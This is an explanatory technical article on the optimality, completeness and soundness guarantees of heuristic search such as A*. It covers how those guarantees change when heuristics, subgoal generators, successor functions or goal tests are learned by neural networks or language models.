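# Optimality and Completeness Guarantees in Search with Learned Heuristics

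## Heuristic search and the guarantees it gives

Heuristic search algorithms look for a path from a starting point to a goal when there are too many possible positions to examine them all. Route planners, puzzle solvers and some theorem provers use them. To reduce the number of positions examined, these algorithms use a heuristic, which is an estimate of the remaining cost from each position to the goal. The best known is A* (pronounced "A star"). Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced it in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968) and proved that it finds a lowest-cost path as long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost.

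For decades people wrote such estimates by hand, or computed them from simplified versions of the problem, and could prove that the estimates met the condition. Many newer estimates come from neural networks, and most of those have no such proof. Whether a classical guarantee still holds for them depends on which property of the estimate its proof uses, and where.

### States, steps and the OPEN list

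A search problem has a start state, a test for goal states, and a successor function that takes a state and returns every state one step away, with the cost of each step. Together these define a state graph. The whole graph is rarely held in memory. Rubik's Cube, for example, has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ reachable states, and a search builds only the part it visits. Expanding a state means calling the successor function on it, and search effort is usually measured in expansions. The search keeps states it has generated but not yet expanded in the OPEN list, and expanded states in the CLOSED list.

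Best-first search, as described in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\** (Dechter and Pearl, 1985), repeatedly removes the state with the lowest priority value from OPEN. If that state is a goal, the search stops and traces the path back to the start. Otherwise, it expands the state and records for each successor s the value g(s), the cost of the best path found so far from the start to s. When the search finds a lower-cost path to a known state, it keeps that path. If it had already expanded the state, it also moves the state from CLOSED back to OPEN, which is called reopening. If OPEN becomes empty, no solution exists.

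Several search algorithms differ only in the priority they use. Dijkstra's algorithm uses g(s) alone. A* uses f(s) = g(s) + h(s), where h(s) is the heuristic, so f estimates the cost of a whole path through s. Weighted A* uses g(s) + w·h(s) with w above 1, and greedy best-first search uses h(s) and ignores the cost of reaching s. In *Heuristic Search Viewed as Path Finding in a Graph*, Pohl (1970) covered all four with the single priority (1 − ω)·g + ω·h. Setting ω to 0 leaves g alone, ½ gives the ordering of A*, and 1 gives greedy search.

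A graph with four states can show the differences. Steps from the start S to A and B cost 1 and 2, respectively, and a step from either A or B to the goal G costs 3. The cheapest solution goes through A and costs C* = 4, while the path through B costs 5. Let the heuristic estimates be h(S) = 4, h(A) = 3, h(B) = 2 and h(G) = 0. The true remaining costs h* are 4, 3, 3 and 0, so the estimate is exact except at B, where it is one too low.

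A* expands S and puts both successors on OPEN with the same value, since f(A) = 1 + 3 = 4 and f(B) = 2 + 2 = 4. If it expands A next, it generates G with f(G) = 4. Because A* breaks ties in favour of goals, it then selects G and returns the path of cost 4 after two expansions. If it expands B first, it generates G at cost 5 but does not stop, because it tests for the goal only when a state leaves OPEN, and A with f = 4 is ahead of G with f = 5. Expanding A lowers the cost of G to 4, and A* returns the same path after three expansions.

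| Algorithm | Priority | States expanded, in order | Cost returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | g | S, A, B | 4 |
| A* | g + h | S, A (or S, B, A) | 4 |
| Weighted A*, w = 2 | g + 2h | S, B | 5 |
| Greedy best-first | h | S, B | 5 |

### Five separate guarantees

A search is sound if every solution it returns is valid. It is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. It is optimal if the solution it returns has the lowest possible cost, C*, and bounded-suboptimal if that solution costs at most w·C* for a factor w fixed in advance. A fifth kind of guarantee limits search effort, usually with an upper bound on the number of expansions.

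An algorithm can have some of these properties without the others. Greedy search on the four-state graph is sound and complete but returns the worse path. Dijkstra's algorithm is optimal, but no computer could run it to the end on a well-scrambled Rubik's Cube. Orseau and Lelis (2021), in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, deliberately give up optimality. They try to minimise the total work of the search and accept whatever path it finds.

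The quality of a heuristic has its greatest effect on search effort. Pohl derived the worst case for an infinite binary tree whose goal lies k steps from the root. If the heuristic is wrong by at most ε steps at every node, a search with the A* priority may expand 2^ε·k + 1 nodes. A perfect heuristic needs k + 1, and each further step of possible error roughly doubles the worst-case number of expansions.

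### Why A* returns a cheapest path

A heuristic h is admissible if h(s) ≤ h*(s) for every state s, where h*(s) is the true remaining cost from s. Hart and colleagues proved that A* finds an optimal solution if its heuristic is admissible and it can reopen states.

The proof needs one lemma. Let P be any optimal path from the start to a goal. Until A* stops, OPEN always contains a state n on P whose g(n) is the lowest possible cost of reaching n from the start. At the beginning, n is the start state. Later, let s be the last state along P that A* has expanded with its lowest cost. Expanding s also gave the next state on P its lowest cost. That next state must be on OPEN because A* has not yet expanded it at that cost, and if A* expanded it earlier at a higher cost, reopening has put it back.

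For this n, admissibility gives

f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + h*(n) = C*.

Suppose A* were about to return a goal with cost above C*. The heuristic is 0 at goals, so the goal's f equals its cost and is also above C*. But n is on OPEN with f(n) ≤ C*, and A* always selects the node with the lowest f, so it would have selected n first. This contradiction proves the theorem.

Only the inequality for n depends on admissibility. If the heuristic overestimates at n, the search can return a suboptimal goal while n is still on OPEN.

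### What consistency adds

Consistency is a stronger condition than admissibility and compares neighbouring states. A heuristic is consistent if h = 0 at goals and h(s) ≤ c(s,t) + h(t) for every step from s to t, where c(s,t) is the cost of the step. Adding up these inequalities along a lowest-cost path to a goal gives h(s) ≤ h*(s), so every consistent heuristic is admissible. However, an admissible heuristic can be inconsistent. Hart and colleagues describe a start state with estimate 8 and a neighbour, 6 units away, with estimate 1. Both estimates can be true lower bounds, but they are inconsistent because 8 > 6 + 1. If every solution from the start costs at least 8, every solution from the neighbour must cost at least 2, so the neighbour's estimate could be raised from 1 to 2.

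With a consistent heuristic, f never decreases along a path, so A* has already found a lowest-cost path to a state when it first expands that state and never needs to reopen it. Without consistency, A* may return a suboptimal path if it does not reopen states. For example, consistency fails in a graph with edge costs S–A = 1, A–B = 1, S–B = 3 and B–G = 3, and admissible estimates h(A) = 4 and h(B) = 0. A* expands B first through the direct edge from S, then finds the lower-cost path to B through A. If it cannot reopen B, it returns a path of cost 6, although the optimal path has cost 5.

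Reopening states corrects the answer but can take many more expansions. In *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search*, Helmert, Lattimore and colleagues (2019) measure the worst case in terms of n, the number of states that some path reaches without f ever exceeding C*. With an admissible but inconsistent heuristic, A* may need on the order of 2ⁿ expansions because it can expand the same states repeatedly. An algorithm from 1977 reduced the worst case to n². Helmert and colleagues reduce it to about n·log C* when costs are whole numbers, by giving the search a budget of expansions and doubling that budget whenever it proves too small.

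Dechter and Pearl showed that if the heuristic is consistent, no other algorithm that uses it and guarantees optimal solutions expands fewer states than A*, apart from lucky choices between ties. For heuristics that are only admissible, they showed that no algorithm has this property.

Hart and colleagues expected a rule to be consistent if it measures the same features of the problem at every state. A neural network applies one rule at every state, but ordinary training does not ensure that its outputs at two neighbouring states differ by at most the cost of the step between them.

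### Completeness on infinite graphs

On a finite graph, best-first search is complete under any ordering because it eventually runs out of non-goal states to expand. On an infinite graph, completeness requires that every state have finitely many successors and that no infinite path have finite cost. Hart and colleagues guarantee the second condition by requiring every step to cost at least some fixed δ > 0.

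Under both conditions, A* finds a solution with any finite, non-negative heuristic, however inaccurate. If M is the highest f along some solution path, OPEN always contains a state from that path with f at most M. A* therefore never expands a state with f above M, and so never one with g above M. Only finitely many paths cost M or less, so the search must end.

Without the second condition, even Dijkstra's algorithm can fail. Suppose the start state has a direct step of cost 2 to the goal, and also leads into an endless corridor whose steps cost ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The steps add up to 1, so every state in the corridor has a g below 1, and the search expands corridor states forever without selecting the goal, whose g is 2. Greedy search can fail for a different reason. Its priority ignores g, so a rising path cost never makes it switch to another path. Pohl's counterexample is the heuristic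 1/(1 + h*), which shrinks as the distance to the goal grows and can lead greedy search further and further from the goal. Pohl also proved that giving g any positive weight restores completeness.

### Weighted A* and bounded cost

Weighted A* gives up some solution quality for speed, within a known limit. If h is admissible, the solution costs at most w·C*, and the proof reuses the lemma above. The state n on the cheapest path has priority

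g(n) + w·h(n) ≤ g(n) + w·h*(n) ≤ w·(g(n) + h*(n)) = w·C*,

and the goal that the search selects has a priority no higher than that. On the four-state graph with w = 2 the limit is 8 and the actual cost is 5. Multiplying by w usually destroys consistency, a complication that *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) traces through several algorithms. It happens here too: 2h(S) = 8, but the step to A plus 2h(A) comes to only 7.

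In practice the solution cost tends to stay well below the limit. In *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019) ran weighted A* on 568 planning-competition problems with six admissible heuristics and weights from 1.2 to 16. For five of the six heuristics, the median solution was optimal at every weight. On 400 further problems, including sliding-tile puzzles and vehicle routing, the median rose above the optimum once the weight reached 2. The 568 problems were those that weighted A* solved with every combination of weight and heuristic within half an hour and 8 GB of memory, so the sample probably favours easy problems.

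Holte and colleagues also derived a tighter bound that a program can compute after the search ends. In their example, with w = 10, weighted A* returns a path of cost 22 when the optimal cost is 20, and the computed bound is 1.2 times the optimal cost. Both bounds assume an admissible heuristic.

### Pattern databases

The classic source of strong admissible heuristics is the pattern database, which Culberson and Schaeffer (1998) developed in *Pattern Databases* for the 15-puzzle, a 4 × 4 tray of sliding tiles. The method simplifies the problem, for instance by tracking only seven of the fifteen tiles and the empty square and treating the other tiles as identical. The simplified problem is small enough that a program can search backwards from its goal once and store the exact distance of every simplified state in a table. During the real search, h(s) is the table entry for the simplified version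 of s. Any solution of the full puzzle also moves the seven tracked tiles to their goal positions, so the entry never exceeds the true cost. On 100 standard positions, the tables cut the number of nodes searched 1,038-fold compared with a heuristic that adds up how many rows and columns each tile is from its goal position.

Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, precomputed tables of the number of moves needed to solve parts of the cube. The eight corner pieces have 88,179,840 arrangements, each between 0 and 11 moves from solved, and at four bits per entry their table takes 42 megabytes. Two more tables cover six edge pieces each. The heuristic is the largest of the three entries, which is admissible because each entry is a lower bound on the moves needed to solve the whole cube. The sum of the entries would not be admissible, because one twist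 moves both corners and edges and would be counted more than once. Felner, Korf and Hanan (2004), in *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics*, showed how to divide some problems so that the sum is admissible.

Korf used these tables to find the first optimal solutions to random cubes. He solved ten, each in 16 to 18 moves. But the heuristic's average value over all states was only 8.9 moves, about half the real distance, and the program generated some 350 billion nodes per cube. Korf estimated that running time is inversely proportional to the number of table entries, so halving the time requires doubling the memory.

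### Why people learn the guide

That trade-off between memory and time is one reason to train a network instead. Another is that pattern databases do not carry over to puzzles with new rules, as *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) notes. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, add that good heuristics for complicated problems are hard to design by hand, and that deep learning has done very well on similar tasks.

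Search can be guided by a learned heuristic, policy or state ranking. A learned heuristic is a function, usually a neural network, trained to estimate h*(s). A learned policy π assigns a probability to each action in a state, and π(n) is the product of these probabilities along the path to node n. A learned state ranking only orders states by preference, so its numbers need not estimate any cost. *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues, 2023) argues that a ranking is easier to learn and is enough to choose the next node from OPEN.

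Evaluating a neural network takes far longer than looking up a table entry, so many systems remove a batch of states with the lowest priority values from OPEN and evaluate their successors together on a graphics processor. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (2025) uses this variant of weighted A*. Losing admissibility is usually the bigger problem. DeepCubeA, which solves Rubik's Cube with a learned heuristic, can overestimate the remaining distance and so may return paths longer than necessary. *AAC* (2026) names five more learned search methods without an admissibility guarantee: PHIL, Neural A*, TransPath, UPath and iA*.

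## Soundness and completeness when parts of the search are learned

Besides a good heuristic, the proofs for A* assume that the successor function returns exactly the legal steps, that the goal test accepts exactly the goals, and that the search never discards a state it still needs. Programmers used to write these parts by hand, but neural networks and language models now supply some of them. Whether such a search stays sound and complete depends mainly on which part is learned, and less on how accurate that part is.

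### Four places where learning can enter

A learned component can choose the order of expansion, discard states, generate successors or test for the goal.

Learning the order in which states are expanded is the safest of these. Best-first search on a finite graph is complete under any ordering, so even a network that outputs random numbers can only delay a solution. But the delay may be enormous. A program that expands a million states per second would need about 1.4 million years to expand every state of the Rubik's Cube. Completeness also depends on duplicate detection, which checks whether a state is new. Without it, a search that always ranks two neighbouring states first can alternate between them forever.

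Pruning, or discarding states, does not affect soundness, because every path the search returns is still valid. But it can make the search incomplete by removing every path to a goal.

The effect of an error in a successor function or goal test depends on whether the error admits something invalid or excludes something valid. *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness and completeness separately for each part. A successor function is sound if every step it returns is legal, and complete if it returns every legal step. A goal test is sound if it rejects every non-goal, and complete if it accepts every goal.

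Their main example is the 24 game, in which a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. A state is the list of numbers still in play. The list [24, 1] is not a goal, because the 1 is left over, but a careless goal test may accept it because it contains 24. The search then stops and returns a wrong answer. Cao and colleagues also found a faulty successor function in code that language models wrote for Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks with a robot arm. The code let the arm pick up a block while it was already holding another, and the block it had been holding vanished from the state.

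| Learned part | Error | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of expansion | Prefers bad states | Kept | Kept on a finite graph with duplicate detection; can fail on an infinite one |
| Pruning | Discards a state that every solution needs | Kept | Lost |
| Successor function | Adds an illegal step | Lost | Kept, unless a false solution ends the search early |
| Successor function | Omits a legal step | Kept | Lost if every solution needs that step |
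| Goal test | Accepts a non-goal | Lost | Lost if the search stops there |
| Goal test | Rejects a goal | Kept | Lost if no other goal is reachable |

A program that has the true rules can restore soundness in every row by replaying the returned path and rejecting it if a step is illegal or the last state is not a goal. The search can then continue. Completeness has no equally simple check, because a search that reports "no solution" returns no path to replay.

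### An order that never reaches the goal

On an infinite tree, a search that expands nodes in a bad order can fail to find a solution even if it prunes nothing. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) proves this for the natural-looking rule of always expanding the node with the highest path probability π(n).

Their counterexample is a tree that splits at the root into two branches, each with probability ½. The left branch is an infinite chain. Each node on it has a single child, which the policy chooses with probability 1, so every node on the chain has π = ½. The right branch is an infinite binary tree in which the policy chooses each child with probability ½, so π is ½ at its top node and halves at each level below. Suppose one of the two nodes with π = ¼ is the only goal. Each time the search expands a chain node, it puts another node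 with π = ½ on OPEN, so it never selects a node with π = ¼. Yet an agent that sampled its moves from the policy would reach this goal one time in four.

Dijkstra's algorithm can fail in the same way on an infinite path whose step costs shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Expanding the most probable node first is equivalent to expanding the lowest-cost node first when each action's cost is minus the logarithm of its probability. An action with probability 1 then has zero cost, so the infinite chain has a finite total cost, whereas completeness on infinite graphs requires every infinite path to have infinite total cost.

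Orseau and colleagues correct the order by taking depth into account. Their algorithm, Levin tree search, expands nodes in increasing order of (d + 1)/π(n), where d is the depth of n. Along the chain, this value rises through 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. The goal's value is 3 ÷ ¼ = 12, so the search expands at most eight other nodes before the goal.

A fixed depth limit would also stop the search from following the chain forever, but it can make the search miss solutions. Orseau and colleagues point out that sampling paths from the policy up to a depth limit never succeeds if all the goals lie deeper, however probable they are.

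### Dead-end labels and beams

Classical planners often set h(s) = ∞ when they can prove, using a simplified version of the problem, that no goal is reachable from s, so discarding such a state is safe. A network trained on examples to recognise dead ends labels states without such a proof. On the four-state graph from the previous section, a wrong label h(A) = ∞ makes A* return the path through B, with cost 5 instead of the optimal 4. If the network also sets h(B) = ∞, OPEN becomes empty and A* wrongly reports that the problem has no solution.

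Small error rates compound over long solutions. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 1% of solvable states as dead ends, independently of each other, and the only solution passes through 100 states. The chance that the search keeps all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Converting probabilities to costs can also introduce infinite values. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) analyses systems in which a language model proposes and rates intermediate reasoning steps. Most of these systems estimate a probability of success p, where a classical search would use the remaining cost. Sharon gives two formulas for converting p to a cost, 1/p − 1 and −log p. Both are infinite at p = 0, so if a system scores the verdict "impossible" as 0, the search permanently excludes that state, even if the verdict is wrong. If a large finite number replaces ∞, A* postpones these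 states instead of excluding them and remains complete under the usual conditions.

Beam search prunes by rank, keeping the k best nodes at each depth and permanently discarding the rest, so the number of nodes it keeps grows only in proportion to k times the depth. It misses the solution if, at some depth, no node on a solution path ranks among the best k. Other systems in Sharon's survey keep a fixed number of successors for each node, or discard every node whose f is above a threshold. On a finite graph with duplicate detection, restarting with twice the beam width after each failure restores completeness, since the beam eventually becomes wide enough to keep every state. On problems where the ranking is bad, the wider beams take up the memory that pruning saved.

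Losing completeness may matter little under a time limit, because a complete search that runs out of time also returns nothing. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) tests programs that language models write for planning problems in PDDL, a standard planning language. Some of the programs are search heuristics, and others choose actions directly. Soundness was important for solving more problems, but completeness was not always necessary.

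### Learned subgoals and HIPS-ε

A subgoal generator is a learned successor function that proposes states several moves ahead. A second network fills in the moves needed to reach them. This makes the search much shallower, but the search can only reach states that the generator proposes.

*Hybrid Search for Efficient Planning with Completeness Guarantees* (Kujanpää, Pajarinen and Ilin, 2023) shows how often this loses solutions. With no limit on expansions, the subgoal method HIPS solved 97.9% of levels in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and 95.0% of sliding-tile puzzles with 24 tiles. An older method, AdaSubS, solved 91.3% of the Sokoban levels and none of the tile puzzles. A search over single moves solved every one of these puzzles, so they all have solutions.

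Their remedy, HIPS-ε, adds every legal individual move to the subgoals that the generator proposes. It uses policy-guided heuristic search, Orseau and Lelis's extension of Levin tree search, so each child of a state needs a probability. A subgoal gets (1 − ε) times its probability under the subgoal network, and an individual move gets ε times its probability under a second policy, π_BC, trained to imitate expert solutions. If ε is above 0 and π_BC gives every legal move a positive probability, every legal sequence of moves has a positive probability, so the search is complete.

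Kujanpää and colleagues also derive a bound on effort that does not depend on the quality of the generator. Let N be the number of single moves in a path to the goal, and a₁, …, a_N the moves themselves. If the search uses no heuristic, then

expansions ≤ N / (ε^N · π_BC(a₁) · … · π_BC(a_N)),

up to a small difference in how one counts the root. The factor ε^N appears because the path pays ε once for every move.

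If ε = 0.1 and N = 30, then ε^N is 10⁻³⁰, and the bound is 3 × 10³¹ expansions even if π_BC gives every correct move probability 1. With four possible moves per state, unguided breadth-first search could try every path of up to 30 moves in about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ expansions. The guided search is complete, but its bound is about 20 trillion times larger than that of breadth-first search.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the generator never proposes anything useful. In the experiments the generator usually helped, and adding single moves improved the results even under a tight budget. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with the best ε for each puzzle type.

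| Method | Sokoban, 200 expansions | Sokoban, no limit | Sliding tiles, 200 expansions | Sliding tiles, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single moves only | 16.2 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Subgoals only (HIPS) | 91.6 | 97.9 | 86.3 | 95.0 |
| Both (HIPS-ε) | 93.1 | 100 | 93.8 | 100 |

On the tile puzzles that HIPS could already solve, HIPS-ε needed 95.6 expansions on average, compared with 108.9 for HIPS. So the gain did not come only from solving puzzles on which HIPS failed.

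The benefit was largest when the test puzzles differed from the training puzzles. Box-World is a game of keys and locked boxes in which a wrong key can lead to a dead end. Kujanpää and colleagues added a fourth misleading key to the three seen in training and made the false trails longer. The share of puzzles HIPS solved fell from over 99% to about 66%, while HIPS-ε still solved every puzzle. Larger values of ε did better on these modified puzzles, which is consistent with the bound. On familiar puzzles small values usually worked better, and the best setting for sliding tiles was 10⁻⁵, which puts 10⁻¹⁵⁰ in the denominator of the bound for a 30-move solution.

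An earlier proposal was to try single moves only after the subgoals have run out, which corresponds to letting ε shrink towards 0. This setting worked best for Sokoban, and it preserves completeness on a finite graph. On an infinite graph, the generator may never run out of reachable subgoals, in which case the search never tries the single moves. Kujanpää and colleagues note that this can happen even with a perfect heuristic.

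The guarantee also requires the true rules for what each move does. With a learned model of the moves, HIPS-ε still solved 100.0% of the Sokoban, sliding-tile and travelling-salesman puzzles in tests, but it was no longer provably complete, since one wrong prediction can make the search miss the only solution. Using the true rules to check solutions and simulate single moves restores the guarantee.

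Later tests showed that a complete search can still solve few problems within a limited budget. Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025), in *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, gave HIPS-ε up to 8,000 expansions per problem. It solved 19 of 100 problems in CraftWorld, a game about gathering materials to make tools, and none of 100 in BoulderDash, a game about collecting diamonds. Searches over single moves with an ordinary learned policy solved all 200. Tuero and colleagues attribute the failures to the subgoal generator, which has to generate an entire future state correctly, including the position of every key and diamond.

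Their own method searches over single moves and uses subgoals only to guide the search. For each proposed subgoal, a network gives a probability for every move, and the system averages these probabilities, weighted by how promising each subgoal looks. An impossible subgoal can therefore distort the order of expansion, but it cannot add or remove a successor. On a harder version of BoulderDash, this method solved all 100 test problems with 172 expansions on average. The same search with an ordinary policy solved none, because it had not learned a useful policy after 16 hours of training.

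### Reserving a share of the effort

The ε^N in the bound comes from applying the discount at every move. A search can instead reserve a share of its expansions, for example by taking every tenth one from a plain breadth-first queue and letting the network choose the other nine. However bad the network is, this search finishes within about ten times the expansions of breadth-first search alone. In the 30-move example, that is 1.5 × 10¹⁹ expansions, compared with 3 × 10³¹ for HIPS-ε. Automated theorem provers use the same method, called fairness, when they regularly process the oldest waiting formula regardless of its score.

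Robot motion planning has a version of this for continuous spaces. A robot arm has infinitely many positions, so planners sample positions at random, connect nearby ones when a collision checker finds the way between them clear, and search the resulting graph. If the samples cover the space uniformly, the probability of finding a path, when one exists, approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, a property called probabilistic completeness. However, most uniform samples are wasted because good paths usually occupy a small part of the space.

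*Learning Sampling Distributions for Robot Motion Planning* (Ichter, Harrison and Pavone, 2017) trains a network on earlier plans to produce samples near likely solutions. Of N samples, λN come from the network and the other (1 − λ)N are uniform. Extra samples cannot worsen the best available path, so the classical guarantees still hold with (1 − λ)N in place of N. At λ = 0.5, the planner needs at most twice as many samples as with uniform sampling alone.

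In return, the learned samples made planning much faster on typical problems. In one test, a simulated spacecraft with two arms, whose position and motion take 12 numbers to describe, had to fly through a field of asteroids. The planner came within a few per cent of the optimal cost almost at once with learned samples, but was still more than 60% above it after 10,000 samples when it used only uniform ones.

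The uniform samples were also needed in practice. When 75% or more of the samples came from the network, the planner kept failing on a few problems even as the number of samples grew, because the network had missed regions that the solution had to cross. Ichter and colleagues settled on an even split. The network also cut corners through obstacles, but this did not affect soundness because the collision checker rejects such paths.

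### Tree of Thoughts

A language model can fill all four places at once. In Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023), the model generates several possible next steps of reasoning ("thoughts"), rates the partial solutions and, in some tasks, checks whether the result is acceptable. A conventional program stores the tree and selects what to expand.

In Sharon's analysis, a state is the text of the problem followed by the sequence of thoughts so far. The number of possible next thoughts grows exponentially with their length, so the model generates only a handful. Expanding the same state again may produce different ones. Most completeness proofs assume that expanding a state generates all its successors, but here a state on the CLOSED list may have successors that the search has never generated.

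Suppose each step of a solution requires one particular thought, which the model produces with probability 0.2 per sample, and the system takes five samples per state. It misses the required thought at each step about a third of the time. For a three-step solution, as in the 24 game, the chance that all three thoughts appear is about 30%, even if the ratings are perfect. A search that kept resampling every state would eventually find the solution, provided these probabilities did not shrink towards zero. Tree of Thoughts instead uses fixed limits on depth, branching and beam width.

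Soundness depends on the final check. For the 24 game, a program can evaluate the arithmetic and confirm that the answer uses the right numbers, so it can reject wrong answers. For creative writing, no program can decide whether a text meets the requirements, and Tree of Thoughts uses the model's own judgement. Several systems fall between these cases and are less safe than they look. Some of the mathematics systems in Sharon's survey compare the final answer with a reference answer, which exists in a benchmark but not for a new question. Another system checks whether a description of the world meets the goal, but the language model itself updates that description.

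*Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed Tree of Thoughts and other methods for planning with language models, and judged them neither sound nor complete. This is a fair judgment of the search itself in Tree of Thoughts, since the model can propose illegal steps. An exact check of the whole solution makes the system sound, but it cannot recover solutions that the model never proposed or that the beam discarded.

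### Thought of Search

Katz and colleagues propose using the language model before the search instead of during it. The model writes the successor function and the goal test in Python, a person checks the code, and a standard algorithm such as breadth-first search then runs without calling the model again. If both functions are correct, the system inherits the algorithm's soundness and completeness. With breadth-first search, it also finds a solution with the fewest steps.

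Katz and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code for the 24 game five times. It needed an average of 1.2 attempts to produce a valid successor function and one attempt for the goal test. With each of the five versions, breadth-first search solved all 1,361 of the 1,362 puzzles that they count as solvable and reported that the remaining one has no solution. The whole set took between 1.9 and 6.8 seconds, about as long as a single call to GPT-4. Tree of Thoughts made about 100 calls per puzzle and solved 75% of a sample of 100. The game has at most 4,573 states per puzzle, so it does not need a heuristic. Larger problems would, and on a finite graph a learned order of expansion could be added without losing soundness or completeness.

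The guarantees then depend on the code being correct, which is harder to judge than it may seem. One successor function that Katz and colleagues print returns only the positive difference of two numbers. From [6, 4] it produces 2 but not −2, which makes it incomplete by the definition of Cao and colleagues. The omission is harmless, because changing signs converts any route to 24 through negative numbers into one without them. The goal test printed beside it has a more serious flaw, because it requires the result to equal 24 exactly, although the computer rounds fractions. The only solution for the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which the computer evaluates to slightly less than 24. The test therefore rejects it, and the search reports that the puzzle has no solution.

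Cao and colleagues tried to remove the person from this process. Their system, AutoToS, runs the model's code on a set of tests and returns any failures to the model for correction. The tests include known goals and non-goals, states with known successors, and simple rules that every legal step must obey. In the 24 game, for example, each move must shorten the list by one. Across five problem types, most of the models tested reached 100% accuracy in at least one of five attempts.

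Passing the tests does not prove that the code is correct, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. In one Sokoban experiment, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a function that checked for walls but ignored the other boxes, so the player could push one box into a square that already held another. The code passed every test, yet it solved none of the evaluation problems correctly. After they added a rule that no two objects may share a square, the model's average accuracy on Sokoban rose to 82%. They also ran every solution through an independent validator, which catches illegal plans but cannot detect solutions that the search missed because of faulty code.

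## How much a learned overestimate can cost

A learned heuristic that overestimates can make A* return a suboptimal solution. The solution's cost exceeds the optimal cost by at most the heuristic's largest overestimate along an optimal path. On a large problem, nobody knows how large that overestimate is, so researchers have tried to train networks that rarely overestimate and to derive statistical guarantees from samples.

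### The largest overestimate on an optimal path

The optimality proof in the first section uses admissibility only at n, a state on an optimal path P that is on OPEN with its lowest possible g when the search is about to stop. Futuhi and Sturtevant work out what happens without it. If A* can reopen states, the cost C of its solution satisfies

C ≤ C* + max (h(s) − h*(s)), where s ranges over the states on P.

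They assume that h is 0 at goals and finite wherever a goal is reachable. When A* selects a goal ahead of n, the goal's priority, which equals C, is at most f(n). Therefore

C ≤ f(n) = g(n) + h*(n) + (h(n) − h*(n)) = C* + (h(n) − h*(n)),

and the overestimate at n is at most the largest one on P. If h overestimates nowhere on P, the maximum is 0 and A* returns an optimal solution.

Overestimates away from P do not affect the bound, because they only delay states that the solution does not need. If a problem has several optimal paths, the bound holds for each of them, so the search returns an optimal solution when at least one of those paths has no overestimates.

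The four-state graph from the first section shows how loose the bound can be. The path through A costs 4, the path through B costs 5, and the true remaining cost from A is 3. With h(B) fixed at 2, raising h(A) has these effects:

| h(A) | Overestimate at A | Bound on cost | Cost returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

With h(A) = 5, A* expands B first and generates the goal with f = 5. A has f = 6, so the search stops at the goal and returns the worse path. With h(A) = 3.5, the heuristic is inadmissible, but the answer is still optimal. A* again expands B first, then expands A because its f of 4.5 is below the goal's 5, and finds the path of cost 4.

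All costs in this graph are whole numbers, so an overestimate of less than 1 cannot change the cost of the answer. The same holds for any puzzle in which every move costs 1. If a network's overestimates are always less than one move, rounding its output down makes it admissible.

The bound also has a multiplicative form. If h(s) ≤ w·h*(s) along P for some w ≥ 1, then f(n) ≤ g(n) + w·h*(n) ≤ w·C*, so the solution costs at most w·C*. Which form is tighter depends on where the errors are. Suppose C* is 20 and the only overestimate on P is at a state one move from the goal, where the network outputs 2. The additive bound is 21, while the multiplicative bound is 40 because the estimate at that state is twice the true value.

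### When A* does not reopen states

Many programs never reopen states, because repeated expansions can take up most of the running time. Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer measured this effect on 35,360 route-finding problems on grid maps in *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search* (2014). Weighted A* with w = 10 expanded 3.28 times as many states as plain A*, and 91% of its expansions were repeats. Without reopening, it expanded 0.30 times as many states as plain A*.

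Their bound for searches without reopening uses inconsistency instead of overestimation. The inconsistency of a step from s to t is the amount by which h(s) exceeds c(s,t) + h(t), or 0 if it does not. The solution's extra cost is at most the total inconsistency along an optimal path, excluding the first step, whether or not the heuristic is admissible.

In the first section's example, A* without reopening returns a path of cost 6 when the optimum is 5. The heuristic is admissible, but the step from A to B is inconsistent by 4 − (1 + 0) = 3, so the bound without reopening is 5 + 3 = 8. With reopening, the overestimate bound is 5. Valenzano and colleagues show that, for any admissible heuristic, the cost of the path returned without reopening can grow at worst with the square of the optimal cost.

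Sakaue and Oki, in *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search* (2022), showed that the summed bound also holds when A\* reopens states. The overestimate bound is then at least as tight, and for a noisy network it can be much tighter. Suppose a network's errors along a 20-move optimal path alternate between 0.25 too high and 0.25 too low. Every other step is inconsistent by about 0.5, so the summed bound is nearly 5 moves. The largest overestimate is 0.25, which is less than one move, so A\* with reopening returns an optimal solution.

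### Why the bound is not a certificate

Evaluating either bound requires an optimal path, and the overestimate bound also requires the true remaining costs along it. Anyone who had these would not need to search. The bounds explain how errors in h affect the cost of the answer, but they cannot show that a particular answer is close to optimal. That requires a separate lower bound on C*, such as one from the admissible heuristic that focal search uses alongside the learned one.

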